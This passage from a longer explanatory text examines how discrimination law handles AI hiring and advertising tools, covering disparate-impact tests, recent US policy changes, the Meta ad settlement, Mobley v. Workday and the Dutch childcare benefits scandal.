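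The European test puts a heavier burden on the employer than the American one. In Europe, once the claimant has established facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must show that its method was necessary, including that no less harmful method would have worked. In the United States, the claimant must find the less harmful method. The tool that advances 19% of men and 18% of women would defeat the employer's case under either system, but a European employer has more reason to look for it before anyone sues.

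The EU directives on indirect discrimination protect some characteristics in more settings than others. They cover race and ethnic origin at work, in housing and in access to goods and services. They cover sex at work and in access to goods and services, but religion, disability, age and sexual orientation mainly at work.

Legal tests can also fail to protect people who belong to overlapping groups. David Parris, an Irish lecturer, wanted his pension scheme to provide for his male partner, but the scheme paid survivors only if the couple had married or formed a civil partnership before the member turned 60. Ireland did not recognise civil partnerships until Parris was 64. In 2016 the Court of Justice found no discrimination by sexual orientation or age, and it refused to recognise a new category that combined the two. Crenshaw had criticised US courts in 1989 for similar reasoning about Black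 women.

### Why judges' decisions are hard to turn into code

*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, argues that developers cannot build the European test into software. Judges decide case by case which groups to compare, how large a disadvantage must be to count, what evidence to accept and what justifies the disadvantage. They often rely on common sense instead of statistics and have not set fixed thresholds. A developer who picks one fairness measure and one cut-off is therefore making choices that the law leaves to judges.

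The choice of comparison alone can reverse the result. Suppose the 1,000 applicants had applied for two different jobs:

| | Men advanced | Women advanced |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 40 of 400 (10%) | 16 of 160 (10%) |
| Sales | 120 of 400 (30%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Both jobs | 160 of 800 (20%) | 28 of 200 (14%) |

The six-point gap disappears within each job. It arises only because most women applied for the job that was harder to get. If they preferred that job, the employer has a good answer to the complaint, but if the employer advertised the sales job mainly to men, the figures for each job hide the effect of that advertising. No calculation on these numbers can distinguish the two situations.

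Wachter and colleagues propose a statistical measure called conditional demographic disparity, which compares a group's share of the rejected applicants with its share of the successful ones, first overall and then within categories such as the job applied for. In this example, women make up 21% of the rejected applicants and 15% of the successful ones, but within each job the two shares are equal. The court would see both results and decide which matters.

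The European approach relies on judicial intuition, which makes it hard for an employer to know whether a tool is lawful before using it. This is especially a problem for a vendor that sells one product in 27 countries. But a fixed threshold would not provide certainty unless someone also fixed the comparison group, the relevant period and the acceptable justifications. The American four-fifths rule has lasted nearly 50 years partly because it was never meant to settle a case.

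### The US government's change of position

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability as far as possible and directed federal agencies to give its enforcement low priority. According to the order, such liability creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of unlawful discrimination where groups have different outcomes, a passage the Justice Department later quoted. A president cannot repeal a statute by executive order but can influence which cases the government brings.

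The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective 21 July 2026. Under that test, a neutral lending criterion could violate the rules because of its results alone. The bureau now holds that the Act does not allow claims based only on results. Lenders still may not treat people worse because of race or sex, or deliberately use a proxy to do so. But a card issuer whose credit model unintentionally rejects Black applicants at a higher rate now has much less federal legal reason to look for a fairer model.

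On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, issued an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. In the office's view, a disparity should matter only as a way to "smoke out" intentional discrimination, according to passages that Sullivan & Cromwell's *DOJ Issues Opinion on Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026) quotes. The office set three limits:

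- The employer needs to show only that a practice rationally serves a "valid business purpose".
- The claimant must identify the specific practice and prove that it caused the disparity.
- The claimant must also identify an available alternative that would be equally effective for the employer and cause less disparity.

The first limit makes the biggest difference. The office presumes that background checks, aptitude tests, SAT scores and similar tools are related to the job, and would allow liability only for irrational or arbitrary practices with no plausible connection to it. For example, an employer could still lose for interviewing only people with purple shoelaces. But an employer that used the screening tool would need almost no evidence that its scores predict good work, and the women would have to prove the case for an alternative.

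The EEOC then announced plans to withdraw the 1978 guidelines, including the four-fifths rule. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the agency planned to issue a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency sent the withdrawal to the White House for review. The agency had not published the final rule by early December. A separate proposal would end the guidelines' requirement that employers keep records for analysing hiring methods by race, sex and ethnicity.

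Other agencies moved faster. The federal personnel office, OPM, removed references to the guidelines from its hiring rules, effective 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM removes uniform guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*. The same month, the Education Department dropped its rule against school policies with unintended discriminatory effects (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). On 28 October the EEOC voted 2–1 to withdraw its 2012 guidance on applicants' criminal records. *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (Colvin, 2026) describes that guidance as cautioning employers against considering arrests and convictions.

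### What survives

The three-step test remains in Title VII, and only Congress can remove it. Private claimants and state agencies can still use it, as National Law Review points out. The Justice Department's opinion does not bind courts, but a court could find its reasoning persuasive, and the Supreme Court could hold that the Constitution limits or forbids this kind of liability.

Withdrawing the guidelines would also deprive employers of a recognised method for proving that a test is related to the job. Employers would still have to prove this in court, but with less idea of what evidence the judge will accept. Some judges may keep using the guidelines' methods, which rest on decades of research into testing.

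In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, though it warned against imposing liability based on a statistical disparity alone. The federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to withdraw its regulation on such claims, but doing so would not overturn the Court's decision. The Act also covers mortgages, so mortgage lenders can still face disparate-impact claims that credit card issuers would not face under the new Regulation B.

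Several states have gone in the other direction. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating against protected groups, or from using zip codes as a proxy for them. Under California's regulations on automated hiring tools, in force since October 2025, whether an employer tested for bias is relevant evidence in a discrimination case. The California rule gives employers a reason to look for disparities they might otherwise prefer not to know about.

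The next important ruling may come from *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education*, a school admissions case that the Supreme Court agreed to hear on 19 October 2026, according to the civil rights research group PRRAC (2026). The Maryland district had begun considering the poverty levels of applicants' schools when choosing pupils for selective programmes. The share of Asian American pupils then fell, and a group of parents sued. The lower courts dismissed the case because Asian American applicants were still not underrepresented compared with the applicant pool. *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (Balingit, 2026) reports that the justices will consider whether people who say a race-neutral policy targeted them must show disproportionate harm to prove intentional discrimination.

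The case is not about Title VII, but Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* notes that it could affect employment law. It could also affect how developers search for less discriminatory models. A developer who compares 100 neutral models and picks one because it selects more Black applicants has chosen a race-neutral rule with its racial effects in mind. If the Court decides that choosing a rule for that purpose can be unlawful even when no group ends up underrepresented, developers may become more reluctant to run such searches.

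### Whether effects alone should create liability

The Office of Legal Counsel's main argument is that liability for effects pushes employers into the discrimination the law forbids. It calls the EEOC's approach a "qualified racial-proportionality mandate". An employer that fears a claim can protect itself by tracking how many positions each racial group gets and making sure each gets enough, but any position it reassigns for that reason is taken from someone of another race.

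In 2003, New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters promotion exams. On the lieutenant exam, 25 of 43 white candidates passed, along with 6 of 19 Black candidates and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates. The Black pass rate was 54% of the white rate, below the four-fifths threshold. The city discarded the results, citing the risk of a disparate-impact claim, and some firefighters who had passed sued the city. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that the city had discriminated against them because of race. The city could have discarded the results only if it had strong evidence that keeping them would have made it liable for disparate impact.

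AI strengthens this temptation in one respect, because changing a model is easier than cancelling an exam. The employer in the example needs to interview only four more women to satisfy the four-fifths rule. Adding a few points for a characteristic more common among women could achieve that in an afternoon, whereas a proper validation study could take months.

Defenders of the doctrine reply that a disparity has never been unlawful by itself. It requires the employer to explain a practice, and an employer with a good explanation wins unless someone finds a better practice. Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC under President Biden, says the test for any screening device is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" She argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that these rules protect qualified workers of every background. In an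 essay summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson argue that the Justice Department's opinion misdescribes how the standard of proof works and misreads the statute.

Court decisions are also evidence against a nearly insurmountable presumption. Michael Selmi's *Was the Disparate Impact Theory a Mistake?* (2006) found that claimants won only about a quarter of the cases in his sample of trial court decisions, and a smaller share on appeal. But employers may settle the cases they are most likely to lose, or change their practices before anyone sues, and neither would show up in decided cases.

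The best argument for liability without intent is that an intent test barely applies to a model. Suppose a tool learns from old records to mark down career breaks, which have no bearing on the work, and the employer could remove that input without losing anything useful. Nobody chose the rule, and perhaps nobody knows it exists. If women must prove that someone meant to exclude them, they have no claim, however many of them the tool rejects. An intent test also favours employers that never examine their tools over those that do, because keeping a tool after finding a disparity looks more like intent.

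White and male applicants would lose this protection too. Most of the newer language models in Gao and colleagues' audit favoured Black or female names, though probably no employer had asked for that. A man passed over by one of these models would find it as hard to prove an employer's intent as a woman passed over by an older one.

The incentives both sides describe are probably real, and which is stronger depends largely on the second step of the test. An employer that can show at reasonable cost that a tool measures what the job needs has little reason to adjust its selection rates by race. But if proof is expensive or unpredictable, matching selection rates across races becomes the cheaper defence. The Office of Legal Counsel would remove this pressure by requiring almost no proof, but that would also protect tools that exclude people for no good reason. Clearer standards for validating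 AI tools would reduce the pressure while keeping the test.

### Duties that apply before anyone complains

The disparate-impact test applies after someone challenges a decision. Colorado legislators tried to act earlier. The state's 2024 AI law, SB 24-205, would have required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Its definition covered unlawful "differential treatment or impact" that disfavours an individual or a group. Companies using AI for decisions such as hiring and lending would have had to run a risk-management programme, complete yearly impact assessments, and report any discrimination they discovered to the state's attorney general.

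President Trump criticised the law in an executive order of December 2025, saying it might force models to produce false results to avoid affecting groups differently. The law never took effect. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with SB 26-189, which applies from January 2027.

The new law's main change is to remove the duties aimed at prevention, which were the general duty of care and the assessments that went with it. It concentrates on rights that people exercise individually: notice that an automated system is involved, an explanation after an unfavourable decision, correction of wrong personal data and review by a human. The 2024 law had also provided for notice, reasons, correction and appeal.

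This is a considerable loss for the 172 women whom the screening tool rejected. Each could learn that software had scored her, ask a person to look again, and have a wrongly listed career break corrected. But if her career break was recorded accurately, she would have nothing to correct, and an explanation of her own score would not show her that the tool advanced 14% of women and 20% of men. Under the old law, the employer itself would have had to look for the risk of such a disparity.

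The replacement has advantages. "Reasonable care" gave companies little guidance where measures of fairness conflict, as they did in the COMPAS dispute, and small firms would have struggled with the paperwork. A right to correct a wrong record is specific and useful. Ordinary discrimination law still applies to AI in Colorado.

The European Union's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. This year's amendments delayed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. The law on indirect discrimination already applies to employers that use these systems.

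### Groups that no law lists

Each of these laws depends on its own list of protected characteristics, but a model can disadvantage groups that the lists don't cover. A hiring model might learn that people who apply at four in the morning tend to resign sooner, and reject them. These applicants may work night shifts, have small children or sleep badly. If the pattern doesn't track sex, race or another listed trait, they have no discrimination claim in most places.

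Wachter argues in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022) that the law should protect groups that algorithms sort people into, such as dog owners, video gamers and users of a particular web browser. One common reason for protecting race or sex is that people cannot change it, or should not have to. Wachter argues that membership of an algorithmic group is just as fixed in practice. People do not know that the group exists or what puts them in it. Its boundaries may move each time a developer retrains the model, and it may not match any concept a person would recognise. Someone who learns that a job needs a driving licence can take lessons, but someone rejected for an unknown combination of browser, typing speed and time of day cannot do anything about it.

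Some European law could be read to protect algorithmic groups. The EU's employment directives have closed lists of protected grounds, but the European Convention on Human Rights also prohibits discrimination based on "other status", and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights introduces its list with "such as". Wachter concludes that courts do not currently interpret the law to cover algorithmic groups, so protecting them would require a change in interpretation or legislation.

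Every model sorts people into groups, so if every group deserved protection, an employer would have to justify every distinction its software draws. To address this, Wachter asks whether the criteria are acceptable for the decision, including whether they are stable and people can understand them. This duty would be workable, but it looks more like a general requirement to decide on reasonable grounds than a ban on discrimination. US employment law has mostly avoided such a requirement, so employers there can usually reject someone on unreasonable grounds.

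Others may worry that a longer list would weaken protection for the groups already on it. Existing lists reflect long histories of exclusion, in which the same people met hostility from employers, landlords, schools and the police. People who use a particular browser have no such history. Those who think discrimination requires a socially salient group would say that Wachter's dog owners have suffered bad luck or bad decision-making, which a different law should address. The EU's data protection rules, for example, already restrict important decisions made entirely by machine.

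This objection is weaker if one vendor's model screens applicants for most employers in an industry. The people it rejects at four in the morning would then be rejected across the industry, although they share no history and could not find one another. Creel and Hellman's argument about arbitrary exclusion suggests a narrower rule than Wachter's, in which the need for justification grows with the share of opportunities a model controls. This rule would not need a list of groups, but a regulator would have to know which employers use the same model, and companies seldom disclose that.

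## Why individual complaints rarely remedy group harm

Colorado's new AI law relies on rejected applicants to use their individual rights. These rights help an applicant when something went wrong in her own case, but much less when the harm lies in a pattern she cannot see.

### What stands in the way of a complaint

Smuha, whose distinction between individual, collective and societal harm came up earlier, gives three reasons why people seldom challenge a harmful AI system.

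The "knowledge gap problem" is that people often do not know that a system harmed them. A rejected applicant gets the same email whether a hiring tool marked her down or a better candidate applied. If she suspects the tool, she still has to show that it caused her rejection, and the company holds the evidence.

The "threshold problem" is that each person's loss may be too small to justify the cost of a challenge. In the example with 172 rejected applicants from group B, each had about a 7% chance of being among the 12 who lost an interview. Suppose one interview in five leads to a job worth $10,000 more than the applicant's next best option. Each applicant's expected loss is then about $140, which would pay for little of a lawyer's time. Group B as a whole loses about $24,000 in one round of hiring and $240,000 in ten.

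Smuha calls the remaining obstacle the "egocentrism problem". People may agree to a practice because they benefit from it, which can undermine anyone who challenges it on their behalf. Their consent can also expose others to harm. Smuha cites the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen's point that a company can use one person's data to target another who never supplied similar data. Suppose 5,000 people let a careers app track their sleep in return for free advice, and the firm finds that people awake at four in the morning tend to resign sooner. It can then mark down anyone who applies at that hour, including people who refused to install the app.

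Smuha developed these points mainly to explain why individual rights fail to protect society as a whole, but the first two apply directly to group harm in hiring. Consent matters less there, because US workers cannot sign away their protection against discrimination in advance. But in *Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld contracts that prevent workers from suing together by requiring them to take disputes to private arbitration one at a time.

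An applicant who gets past these obstacles may still learn little. Suppose the employer tells her, truthfully, that a career break lowered her score from 0.74 to 0.66, below the cut-off of 0.70. The employer would give a man with the same break the same explanation, and neither of them would learn from it that far more women than men have career breaks.

A successful appeal changes one outcome and leaves the rule in place for the next applicant. Appeals can even widen a disparity if some groups appeal more readily than others. The tool in the example rejected 640 people from A and 172 from B. Suppose 64 of the rejected applicants from A and 8 from B ask for a human review, and half of each group succeed. A's selection rate rises from 20% to 24% and B's from 14% to 16%, so the gap grows from six points to eight.

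### Adverts that people never saw

Online advertising is an extreme case of the knowledge gap, since people cannot complain about a job or housing advert that they never saw.

Facebook uses an automatic auction to choose which adverts to show each user, based on how much each advertiser bids and how relevant the platform predicts the advert will be to them. An advertiser can therefore ask to reach all adults and still end up with an audience that is mostly men. Ali, Korolova and colleagues measured this in *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), buying hundreds of adverts for a little over $8,500. Facebook does not tell advertisers the race of the people they reach, so the researchers used North Carolina voter records, which list race, to build audiences in which Black and white users lived in different regions. They then checked where the adverts appeared.

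Researchers ran adverts for eleven kinds of job, with five different pictures for each, and gave them all the same target audience, budget and timing. In the most extreme cases, the audience reached was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi driver jobs. Some housing adverts reached an audience that was over 72% Black, while others with the same targeting reached one that was about 51% Black.

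Competition from other advertisers cannot explain these differences, because all the job adverts faced the same competition. But competition does affect who sees an advert. When Ali and colleagues ran identical adverts with different budgets, the audience was over 55% men for the smallest budgets and under 45% men for large ones, apparently because other advertisers pay more to reach women.

Another test suggests that Facebook's software evaluated the pictures before users could react to them. The researchers made stereotypically masculine and feminine pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square. The invisible masculine pictures still reached a clearly more male audience than the invisible feminine ones when shown to users across the United States.

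The experiment covers only the researchers' own adverts on Facebook in 2019, and does not show how job adverts in general were delivered. The predictions may also have been accurate, if women really were less likely to click on lumber jobs. Accurate predictions would still not help a woman who wanted one of those jobs, because she would not know that the advert existed. Neither the employer nor anyone at Facebook had decided to keep it from her.

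### The settlement with Meta

In June 2022, the US government sued Facebook's owner, Meta, over housing adverts. It alleged that Meta's algorithms for selecting who would see an advert relied partly on characteristics protected by the Fair Housing Act. According to the US Department of Justice's page on the case, it grew out of a complaint that the federal housing department initiated itself, so it did not depend on a renter coming forward.

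The parties settled within a week. Meta paid $115,054, the maximum civil penalty under the Act at the time, stopped using one of its targeting tools for housing adverts, and agreed to build the Variance Reduction System. This system compares the sex and estimated race of the people who have seen an advert with those of everyone eligible to see it, and adjusts delivery to bring the two groups closer together (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2023). Meta estimates race with a version of BISG, the method based on surnames and addresses. When Meta launched the system in January 2023, it planned to extend it to job and credit adverts (Inman, 2023).

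Guidehouse, an outside firm that Meta proposed and the government accepted, checked whether Meta met the agreed targets. The US Department of Justice said court oversight would last until 27 June 2026.

No individual complaint could have achieved this. But *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found serious weaknesses in the settlement's terms. They count impressions, the number of times an advert appears, instead of the number of people who see it. Suppose an advert appears once to each of 1,000 men and four times to each of 250 women. Half of its impressions go to each sex, but it has reached four times as many men as women. The terms also let Meta close a gap by showing an advert to fewer people overall, and let it apply the system only to small advertisers.

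In tests with real adverts, the system reduced the disparities but raised advertisers' cost per person reached. If that cost rises from 1 cent to 1.25 cents, a landlord with $100 to spend reaches 8,000 people instead of 10,000. An alternative method tested in the same evaluation reached more people in every group at a lower cost, so fairness did not require the extra expense.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

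The Meta case needed a government willing to bring it, but the best-known American case about AI in hiring began with one applicant. Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression and a degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use Workday's screening software and has been rejected every time. He allegedly applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later.

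Mobley took his complaint to the EEOC in June 2021, and the agency dismissed it in November 2022, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025). He sued Workday in February 2023. Workday denies his allegations and told HR Dive (2026) that its AI recruiting tools are not trained to use or identify characteristics such as race, age or disability.

#### Whether a vendor can be liable

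Workday argued that it only sells software and that discrimination law covers employers. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The federal statutes define an employer to include its agents, and Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers have delegated a traditional part of their job to it, such as rejecting applicants.

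She tested Workday's position with a hypothetical. Suppose a vendor knows that its tool screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, but the employers that use the tool do not. If the law covered only employers, apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. By contrast, a vendor whose product merely applies criteria the employer chose, as a spreadsheet would, is not liable as an agent.

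Lin rejected the theory that Workday is an employment agency, because Mobley had not adequately alleged that it finds workers for employers. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she also dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims go ahead. At that stage the court had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true, so the ruling does not show that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

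In June 2026, Lin allowed claims under California law too. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Workday's liability under those claims would depend on its own conduct, not on whether its customers are liable. That could matter a great deal when each employer can say it did not design the tool and the vendor can say it did not reject anyone, a situation Smuha calls the problem of many hands.

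#### What the group must share

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) allowed Mobley to invite others to join the age claim. The collective covers people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. It includes them only if Workday also passed that result to the employer or rejected them automatically.

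Workday objected that applicants had different qualifications and that employers used its features in different ways. Lin replied that the central question of the case, whether the system disadvantages people over 40, was common to all the applicants and would have the same answer for each of them.

Software may make it easier to bring a class action. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue Walmart together, largely because thousands of local managers had made the decisions about their pay and promotion. But the Court accepted that a biased test given to every applicant would create a question they all shared. A scoring model is more like such a test than like separate decisions by thousands of managers.

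To seek an order that changes the system, each member needs to show only that the system denied them the chance to compete on equal terms and that they plan to apply through Workday again. They do not have to prove that they would have got a job. This treats the harm as a loss that every applicant suffers before any decision is made, like the drop from a 20% to a 14% chance of an interview, so no one has to identify which 12 of the 172 rejected applicants would have been interviewed. Claims for money could still require individual proof.

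#### Where the case stands

Workday also argued that the federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants sue over unintended disparities. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have taken that view, but Lin rejected it in March 2026, HR Dive reports. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

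More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to refuse a separate request for nationwide classes based on race, sex, age and disability, which it says could include millions of people (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. It also says the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on what caused the rejections and did not analyse age, because the data the parties exchanged do not include it. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

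Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weaker evidence than it seems. If a tool lowers someone's chance of an interview from 20% to 14%, employers without it will reject her 80% of the time and employers with it 86% of the time, a difference that would be hard to detect from her own experience. Complete records of how both sets of employers treated older and younger applicants could reveal the difference, but the plaintiffs have struggled to get evidence. An order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) shows that in January 2026 they asked for six more months and blamed Workday for late or incomplete records.

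### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, tens of thousands of parents could complain and many did, but for years their complaints made little difference. The Dutch tax office pays working parents a benefit that covers much of their childcare costs. From 2013 it used a risk model to score applications, and staff checked those with the highest scores. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the official who checked an application received no information about why the model had given it a high score.

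A check could ruin a family because of how the tax office applied the law. If parents could not prove they had paid their full share of childcare costs, the office often reclaimed the whole year's benefit, even when the missing amount was small. Many parents had to repay tens of thousands of euros. Some lost homes, jobs or marriages. Families with low incomes or a migration background were heavily over-represented.

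The model was only part of the cause. Separate fraud teams investigated whole childminding agencies and treated all the parents who used them as suspects, and the harsh repayment rule would have hurt people however the office had selected them. But the use of nationality made the harm fall more heavily on foreign residents.

Parents who appealed usually lost. The Netherlands' highest administrative court upheld the strict rule until October 2019, and in each case the judge saw only that parent's file. The file showed that the parent had not documented a payment, but it did not show how the office had chosen whom to check.

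Several people and institutions helped expose the pattern. A lawyer, Eva González Pérez, noticed that the tax office had stopped payments to many clients of one childminding agency in Eindhoven. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of more than 200 of these families. Journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws and two members of parliament then pressed for documents. In 2020 the data protection authority found that the tax office's use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory, and later imposed a fine of €2.75 million. The government resigned in January 2021, after a parliamentary committee described an "unprecedented injustice".

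Compensation has been slow. The state promised at least €30,000 and debt relief to every parent it recognised as a victim, and parents with larger losses can claim more. By 2025 nearly 70,000 parents had applied, and officials had recognised roughly 40,000. The flat payment spared people with modest losses from proving them, but it also attracted many applicants who did not qualify, and checking their files delayed help for the families with the worst losses. A foreign parent whom the model flagged but who had all her receipts generally gets nothing.

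### Comparing the collective remedies

These cases involved different ways of dealing with a pattern:

| Remedy | Who can start it | What it can change | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class or collective action | One or more affected people, with a lawyer willing to take the risk | Money for members, and sometimes the system | People who do not join when they have to, who signed arbitration agreements, or whose claims differ too much |
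| Regulator's investigation | The agency, with or without a complaint | The company's practices, through fines, orders or a settlement | People harmed in cases the agency does not pursue; victims often get no share of a fine |
| Court-ordered change to a model | Whoever brings the case, often a regulator | Later decisions about everyone whom the order covers | People already harmed, and groups or uses outside the order |
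| Compensation scheme | A government or company, usually under pressure | Money and debts, but not the model | People who miss the deadline, lack records or suffered a kind of loss that the scheme ignores |

Who is included in the group can matter as much as whether the group wins. In a US class action for money, people are usually included unless they opt out, but workers in an age discrimination case have to opt in. Workers in the Workday case had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to their lawyers, Wiggins Childs Pantazis Fisher & Goldfarb (2026). Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period at issue. If only a million people were eligible, the 15,000 who joined would be 1.5% of them.

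Regulators can act even when no victim knows of the harm, and they can demand records that applicants lack. But their priorities change with governments. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that the EEOC backed Mobley in court before President Trump told federal agencies to give such cases low priority. His case has continued without the agency because the law lets him sue for himself.

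A court order to change the model helps future applicants most, provided that the order sets the right measure of compliance. Meta's settlement shows how a company can meet a target for ad impressions while reaching fewer people. Someone must also keep checking the model after the court's oversight ends.

Smuha proposes borrowing from environmental law, which lets people act before pollution has damaged their own health. Public bodies monitor the air and water, and developers must assess a project's effects before it starts. If a decision skipped those steps, members of the public can challenge it without proving that it harmed them. Smuha wants similar rules for AI systems that affect society's interests. For example, a city would have to publish an assessment and invite comments before buying a system like Smart Check. Smuha concedes that damage to something like the rule of law is harder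 to measure than an oil spill. Disparities in selection rates are easier to measure if somebody holds the data.

European discrimination law does not always require an individual complaint. The director of a Belgian company that fitted garage doors said publicly that he could not hire immigrants because customers did not want them in their homes. No rejected applicant came forward, so Belgium's equality body sued. In 2008, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the *Feryn* case that there can be direct discrimination without an identifiable victim, and that countries may let equality bodies bring such cases. But the director had announced his policy, whereas an equality body that suspects an AI model of discriminating would first need access to the model's decisions.

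### The case for individual rights

A mother who has lost her childcare benefit needs the money this month, and an investigation that ends in four years will come too late to help with her rent. A right to human review can fix her case while the pattern is still unknown. It can also fix errors unrelated to any group, such as a record that belongs to someone with the same name.

Collective remedies can sacrifice some people's interests for others'. Lawyers who represent thousands of people may accept a settlement that suits most of them but does little for those with the largest losses. A flat payment has a similar effect. Someone who can bring her own claim does not have to accept what others agreed for her. She can also tell her story to someone who must respond, which many of the Dutch parents wanted as much as compensation.

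Collective cases often begin with individual ones. Mobley could bring his collective case because the law gave him an individual claim. González Pérez found a pattern in Eindhoven by comparing the files of parents who had each come to her for help. If no parent had been able to object, she would have had fewer files to compare.

Individual rights would help people find patterns more often if complaints were collected together. A regulator could require companies to record who asks for a review, which group they belong to if they choose to disclose it, and how often the reviewer changes the result. An explanation could also include the tool's selection rates for men and women. The applicant with the career break would then learn that the break lowered her score by eight points, and that the tool advanced 20% of men and 14% of women.
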